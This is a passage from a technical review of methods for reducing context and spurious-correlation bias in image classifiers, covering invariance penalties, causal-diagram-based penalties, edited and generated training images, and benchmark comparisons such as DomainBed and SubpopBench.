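where $d$ is the number of feature dimensions, $k$ the number that are invariant, and $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of environments. If the shares of matching images were 95 and 90 percent, $\gamma$ would be 0.1 and we would need nine times as many photographs as with 95 and 80. This also requires the environments to vary in every direction of the context, which takes at least one more environment than there are context dimensions, in line with the result of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

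Even with enough data, the problem may take too much computation to solve in practice. Zhou and colleagues construct cases that an exhaustive search could solve with a moderate number of examples but that, assuming a related problem is hard, no fast algorithm could solve. In their simulations, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method.

Their image experiments support the role of diversity less clearly. On Waterbirds, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74 percent in the "low diversity" setting to 86 percent in the "high diversity" one. But they created high diversity by removing the shared link between bird and background, and ordinary training improved more, from 68 to 84 percent. On Colored MNIST with $\gamma = 0$, IRM still beat ordinary training by 7 points on the worst group. In that setting the environments carried no information about which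 feature was stable, so the advantage probably came from some other effect of the penalty.

Before using an invariance method, they recommend computing each feature's correlation with the label in every environment and measuring its range across environments. For the two countries, the range is 0.3 for the ground and zero for the shape. If the ranges are small, photographs from a different kind of source should help more than additional ones from the same sources. They summarize the ranges by their median over all features, which could miss a single context feature that varies strongly among many stable ones, so it seems wise to look at the individual ranges too.

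### Choosing the penalty from the causal diagram

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no single independence condition is valid for every way a context feature can be related to the label. Any method that always enforces the same condition will therefore fail on some dataset. In their method, CACM, the user specifies how each recorded feature is related to the label. CACM then derives the conditions from the causal diagram and adds an MMD penalty for each.

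| Relation of context to label | Example | The model's features should be independent of the context |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random camera tilt | Overall |
| Label affects context | Builders of Waterbirds chose backgrounds by bird | Within each label |
| Confounding | Region affects both | Overall |
| Selection | Matching scenes are likelier to enter the dataset | Within each label |

These conditions come from a diagram in which the object's features cause the label, as they might when an annotator assigns it. If the environments also differ in the objects themselves, the conditions can change, and each then has to hold within each environment. This solves the problem with the two-region world, where a perfect model fails the overall condition. Animal and ground are independent within each region, so the perfect model passes the within-region condition if the region has been recorded.

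Kaur and colleagues compared CACM with 14 other methods. The table includes their Colored MNIST, a version of it with the digits also rotated, and Waterbirds with and without added weather effects. The Waterbirds figures are worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Colour (%) | Colour and rotation (%) | Waterbirds (%) | Waterbirds with weather (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.9 | 25.2 | 66.0 | 37.0 |
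| IRM | 50.0 | 39.6 | 61.2 | 37.7 |
| Conditional MMD between environments | 29.4 | 32.2 | 77.0 | 52.3 |
| CACM | 70.4 | 54.1 | 84.5 | 70.5 |

CACM has an advantage in this comparison because it uses the recorded colour or background, whereas IRM uses only the environment each image came from. Kaur and colleagues ran a fairer test, giving every penalty the same information, on small NORB, a set of toy photographs in which they had linked the lighting to the type of toy. The correct condition, independence within each label and environment, gave an accuracy of 85.4 percent. Conditioning only on the label gave 79.7 percent, only on the environment 76.2 percent, and on neither 72.7 percent.

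Even the worst of these beat ordinary training, which scored 65.5 percent, so an imperfect causal diagram can still be useful. But when Kaur and colleagues strengthened the wrong penalties, accuracy fell below 40 percent. They chose all settings using validation images that resembled the test images. A user without such images might not notice that a penalty was lowering accuracy.

Users can sometimes infer from the data how a context feature is related to the label, but only under a simplified diagram in which every relevant feature is recorded. In general, they have to know how the photographs came to be in the dataset. CACM also can't remove the influence of an unrecorded feature.

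## Collecting, editing and generating the missing images

New photographs can make up for a group that has none, which weights and penalties can't do. They also help when a group already has some, because they add different cows, poses and distances, whereas weighting only makes the same 25 cows on sand count for more.

New images also let us choose the context. If we toss a coin to decide whether each new animal appears on grass or sand, neither the region nor the photographer's taste can influence the ground. If we keep the old photographs, some of the link between animal and ground remains. Suppose we make four new versions of each of the 1,000 photographs, two on grass and two on sand. Of the resulting 5,000 images, 2,950 match, so the share of matches falls from 95 to 59 percent and the odds ratio from 361 to about 2.

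Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, give a formal version of this argument. They measure the confounding between two features by how much seeing one differs from setting it, added over both directions. In their diagram neither feature affects the other, so for animal $a$ and ground $g$ the measure reduces to

$$2\sum_{a,g} P(a,g)\,\ln\frac{P(a,g)}{P(a)\,P(g)}.$$

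It is 0.99 for the 1,000 photographs and 0.03 for the 5,000 images. Random assignment also removes an association produced by selection. However, discarding some of the new images can restore that association, and collecting, editing and generating images all involve some discarding.

| Route | Main cost | Likely new bias |
|---|---|---|
| Photographing to instructions | People's time, and many rejected pictures | People give up on awkward assignments |
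| Editing photographs | Outlining each object and checking the result | Pose, framing and light stay as they were |
| Generating scenes from text | A few cents per image, plus checking | The generator has learned from web images too |

### Photographs taken to order

For ObjectNet, paid workers photographed objects in randomly chosen rooms, and about half of the pictures were then discarded. It is also much easier to photograph a kettle in a bedroom than a cow on a beach. Because such photographs take money and effort to collect, it matters how many a model needs.

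Most developers start with a network pretrained on a large collection and fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller set for their own task. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) tested whether changes to the smaller set could undo bias from the larger one. In one experiment, pretrained networks learned to detect bags under the eyes from 1,024 CelebA faces. Women made up 20 percent of the people with eye bags, and the most accurate network wrongly reported eye bags much more often for men than for women. The table shows the results for this network when the researchers raised that share in the fine-tuning set, but not in the test set, by either swapping in other photographs or reweighting the ones they had.

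| Women's share (%) | AUC, new photographs (%) | Gap in false alarms, new photographs (points) | AUC, reweighting (%) | Gap in false alarms, reweighting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88 | 46 | 89 | 45 |
| 30 | 88 | 27 | 89 | 34 |
| 40 | 85 | 5 | 86 | 17 |

If half of the faces had eye bags, going from 20 to 30 percent would require replacing only about 100 photographs. New photographs reduced the gap more than reweighting did, with a similar loss of accuracy.

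Wang and Russakovsky also fine-tuned networks on 128 photographs of household objects, 90 percent from COCO and the rest from Dollar Street, and tested them on Dollar Street. A network pretrained on ImageNet had the right object among its top five answers 8.4 percent of the time. One pretrained on GeoDE, a dataset designed to be geographically diverse, scored 13.1 percent. Doubling Dollar Street's share of the fine-tuning set, which took about 13 photographs, raised the ImageNet network's score to 21.7 percent. All of these scores are poor, so I would read the result only as advice to spend a small photography budget on the fine-tuning set.

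The amount of fine-tuning data needed varies by attribute. The researchers compared a network pretrained to recognise gender with less biased ones. For earrings, the choice of network no longer affected the gap after fine-tuning on about 512 images, but for eye bags it took about 4,096. They used a single network design and knew which bias they were trying to remove.

### Edited photographs

Editing can produce an image of a cow on sand without anyone having to photograph one. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, train a second network to separate objects from backgrounds, fill the holes in the backgrounds, and recombine the pieces. A few hundred hand-labelled images are enough to train that network. The method works even when no training image shows an object on a mismatched background, because the sand to put behind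 a cow can come from photographs of camels.

Reddy and colleagues' method needs some mismatched images. For the cows and camels, it would learn to turn sand into grass by comparing the 25 cows on sand with the 475 on grass, then apply that change to the camel images. On CelebA, adding 10,000 generated images of blond men raised accuracy on blond men from 70.6 to 79.6 percent. But the test set contained only blond men, so a classifier that had just become more likely to predict "blond" would also have scored higher.

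*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, July 2026) combines background editing with a change to training. A program outlines the object in each photograph, and an image generator paints four new backgrounds around it from fixed descriptions, such as a misty lake or a forest floor. The program discards images in which a detector can no longer find the object. The network first learns to give similar internal representations to versions of the same object on different backgrounds, then trains on the labels with Group DRO. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

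| Method | Waterbirds (%) | MetaShift (%) | NICO++ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8 | 61.3 | 74.9 |
| Group DRO | 91.6 | 67.1 | 76.1 |
| DFR | 92.3 | 72.8 | 87.3 |
| Generative randomisation | 92.5 | 81.7 | 87.4 |

The advantage over DFR is clear only on MetaShift, where some groups have no training images. In the training set, cats appear only with sofas and beds and dogs only with benches and bikes, while in the test set both appear on shelves. New images should help most when groups are missing in this way. However, an older method that recombines parts of existing images reached 78.3 percent on MetaShift, so the generator may account for only part of the gain.

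On Waterbirds, Group DRO trained on the edited images without the first training stage scored 89.6 percent, slightly less than Group DRO on the original photographs. Wrong group labels may be one reason. According to the paper, each edited image belongs to the group of its new background, but the paper's group counts for Waterbirds are exactly five times the original ones, as they would be if every image had kept its old group. If training used those groups, about half of the edited images were in the wrong one.

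Changing the background also leaves other context features the same. A cow photographed from the side with its head down keeps that pose after the grass is replaced with sand, so pose and framing predict the label as well as before. Some edits look wrong because the rest of the image stays the same. *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (Liang, Tureci and colleagues, 2026) shows that erasing a skier from a photograph leaves the skis floating.

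Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing the Picture*, instead kept the background and edited the person, to measure bias rather than to train on the images. From 11,541 COCO photographs, each showing one person, they generated versions showing a man and versions showing a woman, and kept the 3,973 scenes with at least one acceptable version of each. To pass the filter, an edited person had to resemble both real photographs and people of the intended gender, as judged by CLIP's image codes. CLIP then identified the intended gender in 95.5 percent of the remaining images, up from 83.9 percent before filtering, but this check isn't independent because the filter also used CLIP.

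They searched these pairs with captions that didn't mention gender and measured

$$\max_{\text{gender}} \; \ln\frac{\text{share of the top 25 results}}{\text{share of the whole set}}.$$

Five CLIP-type models scored between 0.23 and 0.29 on the unedited photographs and between 0.22 and 0.24 on the pairs. Smith and colleagues conclude that much of the measured gender bias comes from backgrounds. I am not convinced, because a model that used only the background would rank the two versions of each scene next to each other, giving a split of 13 to 12 and a score of about 0.04. The models' higher scores suggest that they still respond to the person or to flaws in the editing. The editor is also biased by stereotypes, and Smith and colleagues warn that asking it for a more feminine person may produce pink clothes.

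### Scenes generated from text

Generating a whole scene avoids floating skis and takes little time or money. Qu and Xie generated each image in 4.7 seconds on one graphics processor. Yang and colleagues, who built SpuriVerse, paid $310 for 3,880 images. At that price, the 900 images needed to bring the two mismatched groups up to 475 each would cost $72.

An image generator may add an object's usual context even when the prompt doesn't include it. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, generated scenes of objects that seldom or never appear together in COCO. Early attempts contained unrequested clutter, which could include the objects' usual companions. After checking for missing and extra objects and trimming the sets to equal sizes, they kept 44.6 percent of the scenes. Generators also reproduce social associations. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, found systematic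 gender and ethnicity biases in five generators' images of people in various occupations. One of the five was FLUX.1-dev, which Qu and Xie used for their scenes.

A balanced set of generated images can still fail as training data. Liang and colleagues added 229,000 generated images to NICO, a dataset of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, to make every combination of object and context equally common. With images generated from plain descriptions, worst-group accuracy was 33.5 percent, no better than the 35.0 percent from ordinary training. It was 49.2 percent with the same number of images from their own method, which teaches the generator a new "word" for the object in each photograph and then asks for that object in another context. An earlier method that uses a classifier's uncertainty to guide the generator did equally well.

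Plain generated images probably fail because they differ too much from photographs. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), networks trained on real ImageNet photographs were 73.0 percent accurate on real photographs. Accuracy fell to 45.5 percent when the training images came from the old generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, and to 19.3 percent when they came from the newer FLUX.1-dev. The FLUX-trained network had learned its training material well, since it was 95.5 percent accurate on new FLUX images. But generated images needn't increase reliance on backgrounds. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) reports that swapping backgrounds reduced accuracy about as much for models trained on generated images as for a strong model trained on real photographs.

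*From Fake to Real* (2023) describes another risk of mixing real and generated images. Suppose we add the 900 mismatched images to the 1,000 photographs. All four groups are now the same size, but nearly every mismatched image is generated. A model can learn to predict the animal that usually appears on that ground when the image is real, and the other animal when it is generated. It would be right on 1,850 of the 1,900 images, or 97 percent, but would still label a real cow on a beach as a camel. Balancing the images by animal and ground wouldn't reveal this problem.

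Networks can easily learn to tell generated images from real ones. In *Premonition* (2024), classifiers did so with high accuracy even when trained on birds and plants and tested on food. To keep a model from learning this difference, *From Fake to Real* trains it on balanced generated images first and on real ones afterwards, so that it never sees the two together. This improved worst-group accuracy by up to 20 percent over earlier methods. Generating matching images as well as mismatched ones should also help, because a generated look would then be only weakly associated with the group.

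### Does the training carry over?

Qu and Xie tested whether CLIP could learn to handle unusual combinations of objects in general. They fine-tuned all of CLIP for ten passes over ImageNet, pasting small cut-outs of generated objects into the photographs during training, as they had in their tests.

After CLIP was fine-tuned on pasted images, its accuracy gap between the most and least usual pairs in new pasted images was 1 point, down from 10. Some of that improvement may come from fine-tuning on ImageNet rather than from the pasting. On the fully generated scenes, the correlation between accuracy and co-occurrence was almost the same whether CLIP had trained on pasted or unedited images, so the pasting itself hardly helped there.

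A likely explanation is that CLIP learned to ignore small cut-outs, such as a muffin pasted into a corner. That would help little with the generated scenes, where the companion is a natural part of the picture. Qu and Xie had asked for captions that made both objects the focus, so a muffin can be as prominent as the rifle it sits on.

Gairola and colleagues had more success with pasting, by favouring unusual partners. They score each pair of objects by normalised PMI,

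$$\text{NPMI}(c_1,c_2) = \frac{\text{PMI}(c_1,c_2)}{-\ln p(c_1,c_2)},$$

which runs from −1 for objects that never appear together to 1 for objects that always do. In the running example, it is 0.86 for cow and grass and −0.62 for cow and sand. Their method takes the largest object in a training image and pastes in objects that have low scores with it. Compared with standard training, this narrowed the gap between typical and atypical scenes by up to 23.0 points on generated scenes, but by at most 1.6 points on natural photographs. Across the models they tested, the gap on natural photographs was 5 to 11 points, so most of it probably remains.

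Yang and colleagues got a much larger effect on real photographs. They randomly split SpuriVerse's 124 kinds of misleading feature into 70 percent for training, 10 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing, so no kind appeared in both training and test. They fine-tuned two open models and repeated the experiment with five such splits. In the table, "misleading photographs" are the original photographs that had fooled GPT-4o.

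| Fine-tuned on | Qwen, misleading photographs (%) | Qwen, ordinary questions (%) | Llama, misleading photographs (%) | Llama, ordinary questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.2 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 73.4 |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4 | 79.8 | 48.8 | 71.2 |
| Misleading photographs | 45.6 | 81.4 | 59.2 | 66.5 |
| Generated misleading images | 78.4 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 56.8 |
| Generated and ordinary | 64.8 | 74.5 | 71.2 | 64.7 |

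The generated set had ten images for every original photograph, so its size may explain part of its advantage. Yang and colleagues think the models learned a general skill of avoiding shortcuts and using the whole scene. They interpret the drop in accuracy on ordinary questions as a sign that models normally get some of their accuracy from shortcuts.

The models may also have learned a simpler strategy of avoiding the tempting wrong answer that every test question contains. Random guessing scores 40.7 percent, so if every question has either two or four options, about 63 percent have two. A model that ruled out the tempting answer and guessed among the rest would then score 75 percent, close to the 78.4 and 80.0 percent in the table. Avoiding the obvious answer would also explain why accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 and 17 points.

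The two fine-tuning tests differ too much to contradict each other. Qu and Xie trained a classifier on one kind of edit and found that the benefit disappeared when they made the test images another way. Yang and colleagues trained question-answering models on about 87 kinds of misleading feature, and the benefit carried over to unseen kinds and from generated images to real photographs. But the same selection process produced their training and test questions, so their result is more like Qu and Xie's success on new pasted images than it first appears. A fairer comparison would test the SpuriVerse-trained models on questions about Qu and Xie's generated scenes, without selecting the questions for having a tempting wrong answer.

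## How the methods compare under the same test conditions

Gains reported in different papers are hard to compare because the papers' baselines for ordinary training differ so much. A fair comparison needs one team to train every method with the same data, network, and number of tuning attempts.

### Ordinary training against the invariance methods

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, which tests nine training methods on seven datasets. Each dataset combines several sources, or domains. Each method is trained on all but one domain and scored by its accuracy on the domain left out. On a given dataset, every method used the same network architecture, the same random crops and colour changes, and 20 random combinations of settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They also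 compared three ways of choosing the settings.

| Images used to choose the settings | Ordinary training, all datasets (%) | IRM, all datasets (%) | Best method, all datasets (%) | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST (%) | IRM, Colored MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| From each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
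| From the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. On Colored MNIST, IRM had a clear advantage only when its settings were chosen using images from the test domain, which a real user wouldn't have. Networks that use colour score better on validation images from the training domains, so choosing settings by that score favours the reliance on colour that IRM is supposed to prevent. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete until it specifies how to choose its settings.

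DomainBed only partly tests context bias, because many of its domains differ in style, such as photographs and cartoons. There is no obvious reason why a method that removes reliance on grass would help with cartoons. The dataset closest to our problem contains wildlife photographs from different camera sites. On that dataset, ordinary training scored 47.2 percent, IRM 47.9 and the best method 49.3, with a margin of error of more than a percentage point.

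Later papers tested new methods under the same protocol. *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023) compares the whole distribution of losses between domains instead of the average loss, and reports consistent gains over earlier causal methods. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that penalties fail because they raise the training loss, and applies the penalty only among models whose training loss is as low as possible. This approach suits context bias poorly because, when the animals are blurred, the predictor with the lowest training loss uses the ground, and a penalty that can't raise the loss can't remove that reliance.

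### Measuring the worst group

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared methods by worst-group accuracy rather than by performance on new domains. Their benchmark, SubpopBench, covers 20 methods and 12 datasets of photographs, text and medical records. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then reran the best combination with three random seeds. They trained over 10,000 models, some with the context recorded for every example and some without it.

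| Method | Waterbirds, context recorded (%) | Waterbirds, no record (%) | CelebA, context recorded (%) | CelebA, no record (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1 | 69.1 | 62.6 | 57.6 |
| IRM | 74.5 | – | 63.0 | – |
| MMD penalty | 83.9 | – | 24.4 | – |
| JTT | 72.0 | 71.2 | 70.0 | 48.3 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 | 73.1 | 89.0 | 68.3 |
| Reweighting | 86.9 | 71.9 | 89.7 | 69.6 |
| DFR | 91.0 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 73.7 |

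Without a record of the context, Group DRO and reweighting can only balance the labels, and their scores on CelebA drop by about 20 points. Some of that drop occurs because Yang and colleagues used the test images to choose the settings for the results with recorded context, which makes those results a best case.

DFR seems to barely need the record on Waterbirds, but it probably depends on the record more than this benchmark suggests. DFR refits the last layer on validation images, and in the Waterbirds validation set each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so balancing the labels also balances the groups. CelebA's validation images have the same skew as its training images, and there DFR lost 17 points without the record.

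The methods helped when the context was linked to the label or when one label was rare, but not when the test images had contexts missing from training. Rebalancing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on average on datasets with a spurious link, and lowered it by 0.4 points on datasets with unseen contexts.

The choice of pretraining data mattered as much as the choice of method. One network design, given ordinary training on Waterbirds, scored 51.2 percent after pretraining on the usual ImageNet categories, 69.9 percent after a larger version of ImageNet, and 82.7 percent after 3.6 billion Instagram photographs. The size of the pretraining dataset alone doesn't explain these differences, since the same design scored about 40 percent when it started from either of two CLIP models.

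### Choosing settings without group labels

Like JTT, nearly all of these methods rely on validation images with group labels to choose their settings, so someone must already have found the context feature. Yang and colleagues looked for a substitute by comparing selection rules on six datasets. Their baseline was the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. Choosing by overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points lower on average. Choosing by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the label that the model handles worst, lowered it by only 1.8 points and required no record of the context.

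This rule works mainly because most of the six datasets have a rare label, and the models' mistakes concentrate there. In MetaShift, the only one of the six that Yang and colleagues list as having a spurious link and no other problem, selecting models by this rule lost 1.5 points, and selecting by overall accuracy lost 1.9. The rule would fail on the cows and camels. A model that uses only the ground has a worst-group accuracy of zero, but it is right on 95 percent of each animal, so the rule would rank it above a model that uses shape and is right on 90 percent of each.

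Worst-group accuracy can also rise while another measure falls. On CelebA, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6 to 90.4 percent, but the lower of the two labels' precision scores fell from 76.4 to 63.2 percent. If that score is for "blond", as the label's rarity suggests, more than a third of the people the model labeled blond after DFR were not blond.

### Five corrections on 1,000 images

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested what happens when mismatched images are very scarce. Most of their datasets are the size of our cow and camel collection, with 800 images for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric versions, 98 percent of the images match. In the asymmetric versions, one label's images are split evenly between the contexts, while 98 percent of the other label's images share one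 context. In both versions, a rare group has eight training images and two validation images.

The five tasks, with their context features in parentheses, were to judge the brightness of a small square (background brightness), whether a celebrity is smiling (watermark opacity), whether a celebrity is blond (gender), whether tissue contains cancer (a colour cast from the hospital), and how mature an ovarian follicle is (follicle size). The follicle set has 1,507 images, and the researchers kept its natural skew. For each dataset, they trained one 18-layer network from scratch in the ordinary way, then tried five ways to repair it.

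Two of the repairs were DFR and Group DRO. The other three start from an explanation of what the network responds to. P-ClArC finds the direction $v$ in the network's internal features that separates images with the context feature from images without it, within one label. It then replaces each image's features $a$ with

$$a - v\,v^\top(a - z),$$

where $v$ has length one and $z$ is the average for images without the feature. Every image then has the same value along $v$. RR-ClArC leaves the features alone and penalises the network if moving along $v$ would change its output. CFKD uses an image generator to change each photograph just enough to flip the network's answer. A teacher checks the result, and if the true label hasn't changed, the edited image joins the training set with its original label.

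The table shows the unrepaired network's accuracy, averaged over the four groups, and how many points each repair added. The last row shows the same for worst-group accuracy. Every method had the true group labels except CFKD, which doesn't use them.

| Dataset | Unrepaired (%) | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | +1.0 | +10.2 | +27.5 | +28.5 | +43.4 |
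| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | +5.8 | +9.0 | +17.1 | +24.3 | +23.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | +6.2 | +5.0 | +14.6 | +17.4 | +28.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | −1.2 | +4.6 | +6.2 | +21.1 | +27.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +1.8 | +6.4 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +11.0 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | +7.9 | +17.3 | +16.8 | +26.0 | +23.4 |
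| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | +6.4 | +5.6 | +6.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | +10.2 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +7.3 | +11.4 |
| Mean | 64.7 | +4.2 | +6.6 | +10.6 | +14.3 | +19.4 |
| Mean worst-group accuracy | 22.3 | +13.6 | +26.1 | +25.7 | +38.3 | +41.2 |

DFR did badly because on most datasets it had only 32 balanced images to learn from, and the network had already memorised nearly all of them. On the follicle dataset, where it had 372 images and the network still misclassified some, DFR gained 10 points. Group DRO had the same problem, and its worst-group accuracy on the symmetric smiling dataset fell from 7.3 to 4.8 percent. CFKD brought no improvement on the asymmetric tissue dataset, and Delzer and Bender couldn't determine why because judging the edited images requires a pathologist.

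The ranking deserves some caution, partly because Bender is one of CFKD's inventors. CFKD's teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on a balanced version of the data, so CFKD had information that the other methods lacked. The comparison also departed from the normal use of two methods, since DFR usually uses held-out images and Group DRO usually trains a network from the start instead of repairing one. The tuning search was large for the two ClArC methods and almost absent for DFR. On average, P-ClArC's worst-group accuracy was no better than Group DRO's.

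Delzer and Bender then replaced the true group labels with labels from SpRAy, a tool that maps the pixels behind each prediction and clusters similar maps. SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. Across those five, the mean fell from 69.6 to 65.7 percent for DFR, from 71.0 to 70.2 for Group DRO, from 77.6 to 74.3 for P-ClArC and from 79.1 to 75.8 for RR-ClArC. On the follicles, RR-ClArC scored 68.8 percent, below the unrepaired network.

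SpRAy worked well for background brightness and poorly for subtler features. On the symmetric smiling set, it assigned 30 images to one rare group, but only six belonged there. Its automatic clusters were almost never usable, so the researchers drew most clusters by hand, already knowing which feature they were looking for. Someone without that knowledge would probably get worse results.

Choosing settings was the other weak point. With two validation images in a group, the measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. A model that gets a fifth of the group right will get both images right 4 percent of the time. Among 50 such models with independent mistakes, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one scores 100 percent. This most affects methods with many settings. For P-ClArC on the asymmetric blond set, correcting after the network's first layer scored best on the validation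 images, but correcting at the sixth worked best on the test images.

### Benchmarks that disagree

All these comparisons score a method on one recorded context feature per dataset, so a repair that moves the network's reliance from the ground to a fence would look like a success. The datasets also contain unrecorded features. When SpRAy failed to sort the blond celebrities by gender, it often sorted them by background colour.

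The benchmarks also rank the methods differently. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found from SubpopBench's published results that DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was second worst on NICO++. They propose three requirements for a benchmark: ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the results should agree most with those from benchmarks that pose a similar problem.

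To decide which problems are similar, they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious link:

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{ordinary model})}.$$

$K$ is high when reweighting makes the correct labels in the worst group much more probable. It is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 0.18 for MetaShift and −0.47 for NICO++. As it should, $K$ rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the link between bird and background, and fell when they blurred the backgrounds with noise. A version of the ImageNet background test failed all three requirements.

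A negative $K$ suggests that NICO++ is a weak test of spurious links. That would explain some of the disagreement, but noise probably explains more. NICO++ has 60 labels and six contexts, and some methods score exactly 25.0 or 33.3 percent in all three runs, which happens when the worst group has only a few test images. In the SubpopBench results without group labels, DFR has the highest score on NICO++ instead of the second lowest.

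Bell and colleagues advise users to compute $K$ for their own data and adopt the method that did best on the most similar benchmark. In their test, this approach gave the best or tied-best result on five of eight datasets. But it lost nearly 8 points on MetaShift, and it averaged 71.8 percent over all eight datasets, compared with 72.3 percent for always resampling the groups. Computing $K$ also requires group labels.

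### The methods side by side

None of these comparisons includes the backdoor methods from the vision literature. Ye and colleagues' survey places CaaM in a separate family, causal intervention, which DomainBed, SubpopBench and Delzer and Bender all leave out. There is a practical reason to omit VC R-CNN and Causal-LLaVA, which produce captions and answers rather than labels, but CaaM is an image classifier and could have been included. The most similar method tested was reweighting by recorded context, which applies the backdoor idea to the training set, and it did well.

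The gains and the drops in average accuracy in the table come from SubpopBench where possible, with recorded context and settings chosen on the test images. The drops are for CelebA. On Waterbirds, average accuracy rose with every method, because half of the test images of each bird type have a mismatched background. SubpopBench may not have been a good test of IRM, since it apparently used the recorded contexts as environments, and the share of each label then differs greatly between them. The figures for explanation-based repair come from Delzer and Bender, and those for new images come from Yadav and colleagues' tests of edited backgrounds.

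| Family | What must be known or recorded | Causal structure assumed | Gain in worst-group accuracy (points) | Cost in average accuracy (points) | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, resampling, Group DRO | Context of every training image | The recorded context carries the whole spurious link | 9 to 18 on Waterbirds, 25 to 27 on CelebA | 3 to 4 | Empty or tiny groups |
| Refitting the last layer (DFR) | Context of some held-out images | The same, and the network has already learned the object | 22 on Waterbirds, 28 on CelebA | 3 | Too few mismatched images outside the training set |
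| Upweighting mistakes (JTT) | Context of some validation images | Mistakes come mostly from the context | 3 on Waterbirds, 7 on CelebA | 5 | Mistakes with other causes |
| Penalty on recorded context (MMD) | Context of every training image | A diagram that says which independence should hold | 15 on Waterbirds, −38 on CelebA | 3 | Enforcing the wrong independence |
| IRM | Environments where the context link varies | The link between object and label is the same everywhere | 5 on Waterbirds, 0 on CelebA | Under 1 | Habits shared by all environments |
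| Backdoor adjustment with a dictionary | A list of objects or scenes and their frequencies | The entries are confounders, not effects of the scene | No shared test | No shared test | Combinations that never occur |
| Explanation-based repair | Context labels (ClArC) or an expert (CFKD) | The network represents context separately from the object | 26 to 41 on nine small datasets | Not reported | Settings chosen on a handful of images |
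| New, edited or generated images | Which combinations are rare or missing | The new contexts are independent of the label | 12 to 22, no shared test | No shared test | New images that look unlike real ones |
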